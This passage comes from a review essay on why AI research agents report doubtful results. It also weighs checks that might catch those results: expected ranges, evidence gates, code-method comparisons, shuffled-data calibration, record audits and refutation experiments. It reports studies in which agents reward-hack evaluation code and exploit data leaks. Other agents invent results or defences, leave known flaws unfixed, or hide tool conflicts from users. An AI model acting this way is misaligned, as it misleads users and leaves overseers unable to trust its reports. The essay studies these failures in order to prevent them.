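Lack of ability is a less convincing explanation in another case. Eulig gave five agents background notes with a false claim about which particle has more early light. All five calculated the values and rejected the claim. One of them then chose a different measure, the spread of the arrival times, and defended it by saying that the muon's path alone spreads the light over 10–15 nanoseconds, although its own table gave a total spread of 6.73 nanoseconds. The agent had just checked someone else's claim against its data, so it could presumably have checked its own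 claim the same way.

All of these agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6, which was used in 20 of the projects and accounts for 4 of the 7 failures. The other 3 failures came from eight projects with Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The abstract in the conference's listing of *Position* gives 4 failures for those eight projects, not 3. The extra failure is probably a project that the full paper treats as an ordinary failure because its claimed result turned out to be close to chance.

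Eulig was the only person who classified the projects. He presents the projects as proof that the problem exists, not as an estimate of how common it is. The classification also relies on the agents' final reports, so it can't show whether an agent believed its explanation or invented it to defend a choice it had already made.

### Do agents lose sight of problems in long tasks?

None of these studies tests whether an agent forgets a suspicious result. Cui compared long projects with single statements but also changed the question between them, so the comparison can't show whether forgetting occurred.

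Weak evidence suggests that forgetting is not the main cause. In the forecasting and mirror-image projects, the agents described the flaw in the same final report that contained the false claim. Fei and colleagues found that agents gradually strayed from their original goal in only 7.8% of projects, although an agent can remember its goal and still forget a suspicious result. Ríos-García and colleagues found that broader tasks, which presumably take longer, didn't change the pattern of reasoning within a domain.

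One agent chose to leave its lowest score alone, though its log at first suggests that it forgot about it. The agent had to recover physical quantities from data in six problems, and its total score was the average of the six scores. Five were between −2.38 and +0.93, and the sixth was −12.1. The agent identified the sixth problem as the main one, tried once to improve it, failed, and decided that the data didn't allow a better result. It then raised another score from 0.38 to 0.79, which improved the average by only 0.07.

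To test directly whether agents forget doubtful results, researchers could insert the same impossible number at step 5 of some runs and step 85 of others, then ask the agents about it at step 90. If agents recognised the number much more often when it was inserted at step 85, forgetting would be a likely explanation.

### Did training teach agents to favour high scores?

*RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) measured how often agents raise their reported score by compromising the evaluation instead of improving the model. One would expect this from a model trained to maximise scores, but the behaviour doesn't show that training caused it. An agent could also do it because its instructions asked for a higher score and it could edit the evaluation code.

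Agents also overstate their results when there is no score to raise. In most of the projects Fei and colleagues studied, the agent had no numerical target and never saw how the judge would assess its work. Exaggerated claims and circular tests were still common in all eight systems. Training could explain this if models had learned to make their work look successful to any reader. But the systems' similar behavior could have other causes, including the instructions they shared.

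The agents that wrote negative papers in the study by Kirgis and colleagues reported failure openly, which counts against a simple version of the training explanation. Training could still do harm if developers used grades like the full marks given to the mirror-image project. Such grades would reward models for keeping a conclusion after their own review had undermined it.

A developer could test whether training leads agents to report doubtful results by training two copies of one model on the same research tasks, rewarding one for its score and the other for correctly identifying valid and invalid results. If only the score-trained copy then reported results it had reason to doubt, rewarding the score would be the likely cause.

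### Which explanations the evidence separates

Some doubtful results reach the final report because agents don't recognise a fault, and others because agents recognise it but don't act on it. According to the judge, agents left a known serious flaw uncorrected in 82.5% of the projects. Even if a third of those judgments were wrong, the share would still be more than half. More knowledge would not have helped with those flaws, but it might have helped with the faulty power calculation, or in domains where the models didn't know the basic chemistry.

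When an agent never mentions a fault, its trajectory usually doesn't show whether it lacked the knowledge to recognize the fault or didn't look for it. For leakage and manipulated data, the results with direct questions and audits suggest that agents didn't look. The reason is less clear for unusual errors such as the shifting time window in the particle experiment, where agents did well only after they received the right method.

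The evidence also doesn't show why agents don't fix flaws they know about. Training, a deadline, or instructions that call for criticism but not repairs could each explain why the flaws stayed in the forecasting report, and no study here varied one while holding the others fixed.

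## What makes agents check their results more often?

Agents can often identify a fault when someone asks about it, so the easiest remedy is to add a line to their instructions asking them to look for faults. Developers can also build the check into the software, give it to a second agent, or change which experiments the agent runs. These remedies take more work, and much of the evidence for them comes from the people who built them.

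### Stating an expected range before the run

An agent that writes down what it expects can compare the result with that expectation. Before training a spam filter, for example, it might write that the loss should start near 0.69 and that accuracy should end between 80% and 92%, and commit to explaining any figure that doesn't fit. One of the prompts in *Scientific Agents* (2026), which evaluates system prompts for scientific professions, instructs the agent to write down what would count as a surprise before touching any data, and to estimate the rough size of an effect before calculating it.

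In the first section's invented table of 1,000 runs, an agent that had to explain every score outside the expected range would investigate 40 of the 100 faulty runs and 50 of the 900 sound ones. It would miss the other 60 faulty runs because their scores are ordinary. A narrower range would catch more of those but also flag more sound runs.

Tao and Yin (2026), in *When Tools Silently Lie*, ran a controlled comparison that included expectations of this kind. Their agents answered questions about small data tables. A program changed a result on its way from the tool to the agent but left the table intact, so the agent could recover the right answer by looking again. On 118 tasks, this lowered the success rate of GPT agents by 26 to 39 percentage points, depending on the scaffold. Tao and Yin then compared four set-ups:

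| Set-up | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| Single attempt | Answers once |
| Plain retry | Starts again without seeing its first answer, and the second answer counts |
| Verification | Receives its first answer as an unproven claim and checks it against the source |
| Verification with expectations | Does the same, with a checklist of valid ranges, units, denominators and so on in both attempts |

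The plain retry alone did better than the single attempt, because the program corrupted only one result in the main test and the second attempt could see clean data. Anyone who compared only the first and last set-ups would wrongly credit the checklist with that gain. When the program kept corrupting results, agents sometimes checked an answer but still adopted the wrong one. All three remedies also allow the agent twice as many steps.

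Checking a result against a range won't catch every error of this kind. In one example, the tool returns the right revenue, $450,000, but attaches it to the wrong store. The amount is plausible, so the agent has to recheck the table to find the mistake.

A general reminder to check results may not help. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, put faults into the tools of general-purpose agents over 1,920 trials. Agents treated a result as a problem in 91.3% of trials when the tool returned an explicit error message, 58.8% when it returned a plausible wrong value, and 26.8% when there was no planted fault. Adding an instruction to check each result did not change detection. Kraishan tested that instruction only on two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5, so other models might respond differently.

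In a small pilot study, *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026), an instruction to verify automated findings against the image lowered the study's error measure from 83.3% to 50.0% for Claude Haiku 4.5, and lowered it for two other models. None of these drops was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The agents never flagged the conflict between the finding and the image, with or without the instruction.

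The audit instructions that Gyevnár and colleagues tested were much better at exposing altered datasets, perhaps because they named specific steps. But the studies differ in too many other ways to be sure that this was the reason.

### When the wording changes the conclusion

An instruction to be sceptical can make an agent reject more results without making it better at telling good results from bad. In *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026), three commercial agents analysed the same 160 simulated samples, some with a weak signal and some with none, to decide whether anything in the data could predict investment returns. The conditions differed only in one sentence about what to expect.

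| Agent | Found a signal: told it was very unlikely | Told nothing | Told earlier research had found one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus | 32% | 46% | 61% |
| Sol | 19% | 38% | 59% |
| Terra | 34% | 68% | 87% |

The sceptical sentence made every agent report fewer signals. This is an improvement on samples without a signal and a loss on samples with one, and these overall rates don't separate the two. Terra's models provide better evidence of a benefit. The simulated data contained duplicated random shocks, which a forecasting model could exploit much like duplicate rows in a test set. Terra submitted models that exploited this flaw in 19 runs with the neutral wording and in 5 with the sceptical wording.

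Instructions can also reduce checking. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) describes agents that had correctly concluded they couldn't complete an analysis. When a new prompt asked them to choose the approach that best matched the original paper, they dropped that conclusion and invented results, filling the gaps with numbers from the paper. An expected range could have the same effect if the agent treats it as a target, especially if the range comes from the paper the agent is trying to reproduce.

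It may help to require the agent to commit to a criterion for success as well as a range, since an agent without a stated criterion has more freedom to call any result a success. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) tested Claude Code with a similar prompt, which asked for the result closest to the hypothesis. The agent didn't relax the criteria it had written down, but 12 of its 20 plans had no explicit criterion, compared with 9 of 20 under the ordinary prompt, a difference that could easily be chance. At least 10 of those 12 runs ended by supporting the hypothesis, compared with 2 of the 9 under the ordinary prompt.

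Encouragement may also affect how thoroughly an agent investigates. *Trust Over Fear* (2026) compared system prompts that used trust or fear to motivate a debugging agent. With the trust-based prompt, the agent took 74% more investigative steps than it did without a motivational prompt, but found only 25% more hidden problems. The fear-based prompt made no significant difference. Each condition had only five runs.

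Agents don't always tell the user about problems they notice. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026), agents that adopted corrupted results from a search or code tool warned the user in only 4.2% of their final answers. Yet the reasoning of two Qwen models mentioned a conflict in 88–96% of such runs with the code tool. An instruction to check results should therefore also require the agent to report what it finds.

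### Blocking the report until evidence exists

Agents don't always use optional checks. In *When Tools Lie* (2026), agents solved mathematical problems with a tool that sometimes returned a wrong value. In two set-ups they could also call a formal verifier, but they did so in only 26 of the 109 trials where the tool returned a wrong value. They got the right answer in 25 of those 26 trials, compared with 12 of the 31 trials where they did no checking at all. Because the agents chose when to check, the verifier may not account for the whole difference, but the difference is large enough to be a good reason to try making the check compulsory.

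*Evidence-Bound Autonomous Research (EviBound)* (Chen, 2025) presents a system that requires two checks before a result can enter the report. Before a run, the agent submits a contract that names the run, the files it will produce and the metrics it will record, with a type and range for each metric. Three reviewing agents must approve the contract. After the run, a program looks in MLflow, a widely used tool for logging experiments, to confirm that the run exists, finished and saved the promised files. If the contract requires it, the program also checks the metrics against their ranges.

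Chen tested three set-ups on eight short tasks, such as training an image model or exporting a chart, all with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| Set-up | Outcome on eight tasks | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts for self-criticism, no gates | Claimed success on 8, none verified | 24 minutes |
| Gate after the run only | 5 or 6 verified, 2 failed verification | 28 minutes |
| Both gates | 7 verified, 1 blocked before it ran | 26 minutes |

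(Chen's summary gives five verified tasks for the middle set-up, but the task-by-task results give six.)

The first row may make the agents' work look worse than it was. Logging to MLflow was optional in that set-up and compulsory in the other two, so an agent could have done a task properly and still failed verification. Nobody could confirm the eight claims, but some may have been true.

The second gate was also mostly responsible for keeping unsupported claims out of reports. Chen counts the two failures in the middle row as hallucinations, but he also reports that the second gate caught both after the run. The first gate saved the time spent on those two runs. It may also have raised a false alarm when it blocked the chart task because the contract contained placeholder values, since the same task had passed in the set-up without that gate.

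Repeat runs of each task would be informative because an agent may log in one run and forget in the next, though Chen argues that one run is enough because a log either exists or doesn't. Chen designed the system, the tasks and the test himself.

EviBound can stop an agent from reporting work it didn't do, and it adds about 8% to the running time. It helps much less with implausible results, because the log of a run with leakage contains the same inflated score that the agent reports. The sample contract in the paper allows a validation loss from 0 to 5, and the loss from almost any buggy run would fall within that range. A gate that only checks that evidence exists could also pass the misattributed numbers that Alfaqeeh and colleagues found, since those numbers were in the agents' files.

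The gates also don't address flaws that an agent has already written down. A gate could do so by blocking a report while the agent's own review still lists an unfixed critical problem. That might have stopped the forecasting agent that called its baseline broken but kept its headline. Ríos-García and colleagues found that scaffolds explain little of the variance in success, but this doesn't count against such gates because neither of their scaffolds had one.

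### Comparing the code with the method it should implement

A result can have a complete log and still come from the wrong experiment. *Beyond Execution* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents ABE-Ralph, a system designed to catch this when agents reproduce published papers. It starts with a contract that lists the original paper's claims, data, baselines, metrics and essential components. A run must then pass three checks.

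The numerical check compares the agent's metric *m* with the published figure *m*\*. The new method must beat or lose to its baseline as it did in the paper, and the metric must be close enough to the original:

$$\frac{|m - m^*|}{|m^*|} \le \varepsilon$$

With a tolerance ε of 5% and a published accuracy of 90%, a score of 88% would pass and a score of 99% would fail. The semantic check compares the code and logs with the paper's hypotheses and protocol to find shortcuts, such as answers typed into the program. The structural check parses the code for the required components, which can reveal whether the agent has removed part of a neural network to save memory.

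Only 13 of 30 reproduction runs were clean. In 16, the agent left part of the experiment undone, and in 6 it changed the protocol without saying so. One agent was reproducing a system that finds documents and writes answers from them. When the answer-writing part failed, the agent replaced it with an exact-text lookup, which produced matching metrics without any training. Two runs raised false alarms of a sort, because the numbers were right but had non-standard names in the output file.

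Yu and colleagues removed one check at a time. The full version averaged 44.2 points on their overall score. The average fell by 0.7 points without the numerical check, 1.6 without the structural check, and 5.5 without the semantic check. The larger drop for the semantic check fits the lookup example, where the numbers looked fine and only the method was wrong. But the score measures the general quality of a reproduction, so these drops don't show how many faults each check caught.

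Yu and colleagues compared whole systems, and ABE-Ralph scored 58.8 out of 100 while Claude Code scored 51.0. They gave the competing systems the same requirements in their prompts, which makes this a fairer test of enforcement than most. But they also designed the score, and more than half of it depends on things like layout, crashes and completeness.

The numerical check needs a published result, so it can't be used on a new question. It can also reject a sound experiment if it failed to reproduce a paper that was wrong. And if the paper had leakage, an agent that faithfully copied its method would pass all three checks.

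### Running the whole analysis on shuffled data

In *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026) treat the agent as an instrument to calibrate. They give it a dataset and a yes-or-no question, such as whether football players with darker skin get more red cards, and ask for an answer from 0 (strong no) to 100 (strong yes). Then they repeat the analysis many times on altered versions of the data.

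Half the runs use the real data with small changes that shouldn't affect the answer. The team adds irrelevant columns, replaces the column names with codes, swaps the names around, or opens the question with a strong claim that the answer is yes or that it is no. The other half get the same changes, but the team first shuffles every column separately. This keeps the values in each column but leaves no relationship between columns for the agent to find.

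If the true answer is yes, an agent that can tell signal from noise should give high scores on the real data and low ones on the shuffled data. The "Yes check" tests whether the average score on the real data is significantly above 50. The "Overlap check" measures how much the two sets of scores have in common:

$$\text{overlap} = \int_0^{100} \min\big(f_{\text{real}}(x), f_{\text{shuffled}}(x)\big)\,dx$$

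where each *f* is the distribution of scores. Suppose the scores on real data are spread evenly from 60 to 80. If the scores on shuffled data run from 10 to 30, the overlap is 0. If they are spread evenly from 40 to 80, the overlap is 0.5, and a score of 70 on the real data means much less, because the agent often gives that score to noise. Rewolinski and colleagues set the limit at 0.2.

They first tried the checks on simulated data and found that the overlap fell as they added signal. They then tested Codex, running GPT-5.2-Codex, on 11 real datasets, with 100 runs of each kind per dataset. Five datasets passed both checks. Five failed both, and their average scores were on the "no" side, meaning the agent mostly did not claim an effect. The last dataset, on Californian schools, passed the Yes check with an average of 55.8 but failed the overlap check with an overlap of 0.28. A dataset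 on mortgages had a lower average, 53.5, but passed both checks because its overlap was only 0.10.

The agent answered yes at least once on each of the 11 datasets, so a single run would have been misleading. Even on shuffled data, it sometimes reported a strong relationship. In some of these cases it misunderstood statistical significance, and in others it tried several tests and relied on the one with the lowest p-value.

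Asking an agent how stable a conclusion was proved a poor substitute for repeating the analysis. A supervising agent reviewed each analysis and estimated how many of 100 repeats would give a higher score. On shuffled data, its estimates had a correlation of only 0.18 with the actual results of the repeats.

The full procedure takes 200 agent runs per question. Most classifications settled within five runs on the real data, but the three closest cases, where a user most needs help, took far more. The false-alarm rate depends partly on the chosen limit of 0.2. Swapping column names may also be less harmless than the team suggests, because a wrong name could mislead even a careful analyst.

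The checks miss most leaks, as a label shuffle does, because even with a leak the agent would say yes on the real data and no on the shuffled data. Rewolinski and colleagues tested their own method, mostly with one agent, on public datasets that the model may have seen in training.

### Auditing the agent's records

A separate auditor can catch some faults that an agent overlooks in its own work, but it needs usable records. *DiscoveryAgent* keeps a structured record of every query with its code and report. Its developers tested how much this helps an auditor. They took 50 claims from each of three research agents that had built classifiers for variable stars: DiscoveryAgent, Kosmos and a coding agent working in a loop. In each set, they altered 25 claims to make the results look better, then asked an auditing agent to find the altered claims.

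F1 measures the auditor's success by combining the share of altered claims it flags with the share of its flags that are right. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the auditor, F1 was 0.965 on DiscoveryAgent's records and lower on the other agents' records. With only the reports, F1 was between 0.135 and 0.315. Flagging all 50 claims would have scored 0.67, so without the records the auditor must have missed most of the altered claims.

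Auditors sometimes missed altered claims even when the files contained the evidence. One altered claim gave the coverage of some Kosmos data as 58.7% instead of 44.3%. Only three of six auditors caught it, because the summary they found only pointed to another file with the true value. In the coding agent's records, all three auditors missed the removal of a warning that the agent had used the same data to choose and evaluate its model. The evidence of this reuse was scattered across several experiments.

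The developers also gave eight people an hour to find errors in a paper by DiscoveryAgent. Four had only the paper and code, and found an average of 0.25 planted errors. The other four also had the full records and an auditing agent, and found an average of 3.5. The groups were tiny, and because the second group had both the records and the agent, we can't tell how much each helped. The auditing agent also raised at least one false alarm, which it withdrew when a participant pointed to a figure in the paper.

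The altered claims all contradicted the records, which makes them easier to catch than a leak. In one real case, though, an auditor traced some of DiscoveryAgent's predictions to a download of held-out test data. The developers went back to the last clean checkpoint, blocked the download and reran the project from there. In a long project, that could take a lot of computing time, but much less than starting over.

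An auditor's warnings would be less reliable in ordinary work than in the test, where half the claims were false. Suppose it caught 96.5% of false claims and correctly passed 96.5% of sound ones. If 10 of 1,000 claims were false, it would catch nearly all 10 but wrongly flag about 35 sound ones. *MedPhysBench* (2026), a benchmark of medical physics calculations, estimates that warnings from seven models that checked results would be even less reliable. If 1% of the calculations were wrong, no more than 9% of the models' warnings would point to a real error. Six of the seven also raised more false alarms when they saw only the result than when they saw the working.

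An outsider can't audit records that nobody has released, and most of the systems that Ding and colleagues examined had not released theirs.

### Experiments that could refute the claim

An agent can also look for the result that would prove it wrong. *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (Fa and Culjak, 2026) argues that claims agents derive from existing data should be published only with the agent's best attempt to refute them. Researchers have always known they should try to refute their own claims, but serious attempts took time they could spend on another paper. If an agent can produce an analysis with almost no effort, it can produce the counter-analysis just as easily, so there is less excuse for leaving it out.

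Fa and Culjak gave two agents the same American health survey to show how easily agents can reach a desired result. One had to find that people with more vitamin D have fewer symptoms of depression, and the other had to find no link. Both succeeded with defensible methods. The first reported that symptoms fell by 0.045 points for every 10 nmol/L of vitamin D (95% interval 0.023 to 0.068), and the second reported a change of almost zero.

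These results conflict less than they seem to. The second agent gave its figures per 1 nmol/L. Converted to the same units, its 95% interval runs from a fall of 0.050 to a rise of 0.060, which includes the first agent's estimate. The second agent therefore didn't refute the first, because refutation requires enough data and its analysis was too imprecise to detect such a small effect. A reader who saw only "no evidence of an association" could easily miss that.

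Earlier systems already use parts of this idea. *AIGS* (2024) describes an agent that searches a project's history for the largest jumps in performance, then runs the experiment several times with and without the change that supposedly caused the jump. This targets the most suspicious results, but it would miss a leak present in every version. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) includes instructions for some agents in a team to check the others' work for leakage, invalid controls and sensitivity to the seed.

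Fa and Culjak also point to POPPER, a system that designs a series of tests to refute a hypothesis and combines their results using e-values. An e-value is a measure of evidence that averages at most 1 when there is no real effect. With suitable tests, the e-values can be multiplied as results come in, and if there is no real effect, the product has at most a 1-in-20 chance of ever reaching 20. This lets an agent keep testing without raising the rate of false discoveries. But the guarantee doesn't cover false discoveries caused by faulty data. POPPER also analyses existing databases and can't run new experiments.

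Tests meant to refute a claim can also reject a sound one. If an agent runs five independent tests, each of which wrongly rejects a sound claim 5% of the time, a sound claim has a 23% chance of failing at least one. Fa and Culjak don't test whether their rule would make published findings more reliable, so for now only their argument supports it.

### Does a required check become another box to tick?

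Some evidence suggests that agents follow the part of an instruction that is easy to verify and neglect the rest. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) examined an agent that talked with people about their career choices. The agent followed rules that anyone could check from its output, such as a limit on reply length, but it challenged people in about 1% of its turns, whether or not its prompt asked it to. Similarly, a research agent required to state an expected range for its results might write "0–100%" and check them no more often than before.

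A record that an agent ran a check doesn't show that the check was a good one. *Fidelity Is Not Enough* (2026) describes software that reads the logs of agents extracting values from technical datasheets. The software flagged all 50 runs in which the experimenters had withheld the tools for looking up or cross-checking a value, and none of 207 ordinary runs. But its rules test only whether the agent called the tools. In further tests, the experimenters made every call succeed but return either nothing or text from the wrong datasheet, and the log still showed a completed check. Searching the right datasheet for the text the agent quoted was enough to detect when that text came from the wrong one.

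EviBound has a similar weakness. If a metric falls outside the range in the contract, the system sends the task back for "contract refinement". An agent that got 99% where it had predicted 75–85% could then widen the range and pass. Developers could prevent this by storing the original range where the agent can't edit it and requiring a separate explanation for any result outside that range.

*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) argues that researchers who run experiments on AI systems should likewise register their plans before starting. Critics object that this is pointless when an experiment costs a dollar, or that people can manipulate it. The paper responds to the first objection by arguing that cheap experiments make it easier to keep trying until something works, so a fixed plan matters more. The second objection is harder to dismiss for agents, because an agent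 could run the experiment, see the result and then register a matching prediction. To prevent this, the software would have to lock the prediction before releasing the data.

A check is useful only if false results fail it more often than true ones. If 95% of true results and 90% of false ones pass, passing multiplies the odds that a result is true by 95/90, or about 1.06. If only 10% of false results pass, passing multiplies the odds by 9.5. The two checks would look the same in a report that lists only "passed".

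Developers can test whether a check distinguishes bad results from good ones by planting leaks in some runs and comparing how often it stops those results with how often it stops clean ones. The method of Rewolinski and colleagues includes a version of this test, because half of its runs use shuffled data with nothing to find. An agent that answers yes every time without examining its results would pass the Yes check, but its answers on the shuffled data would reveal the problem.
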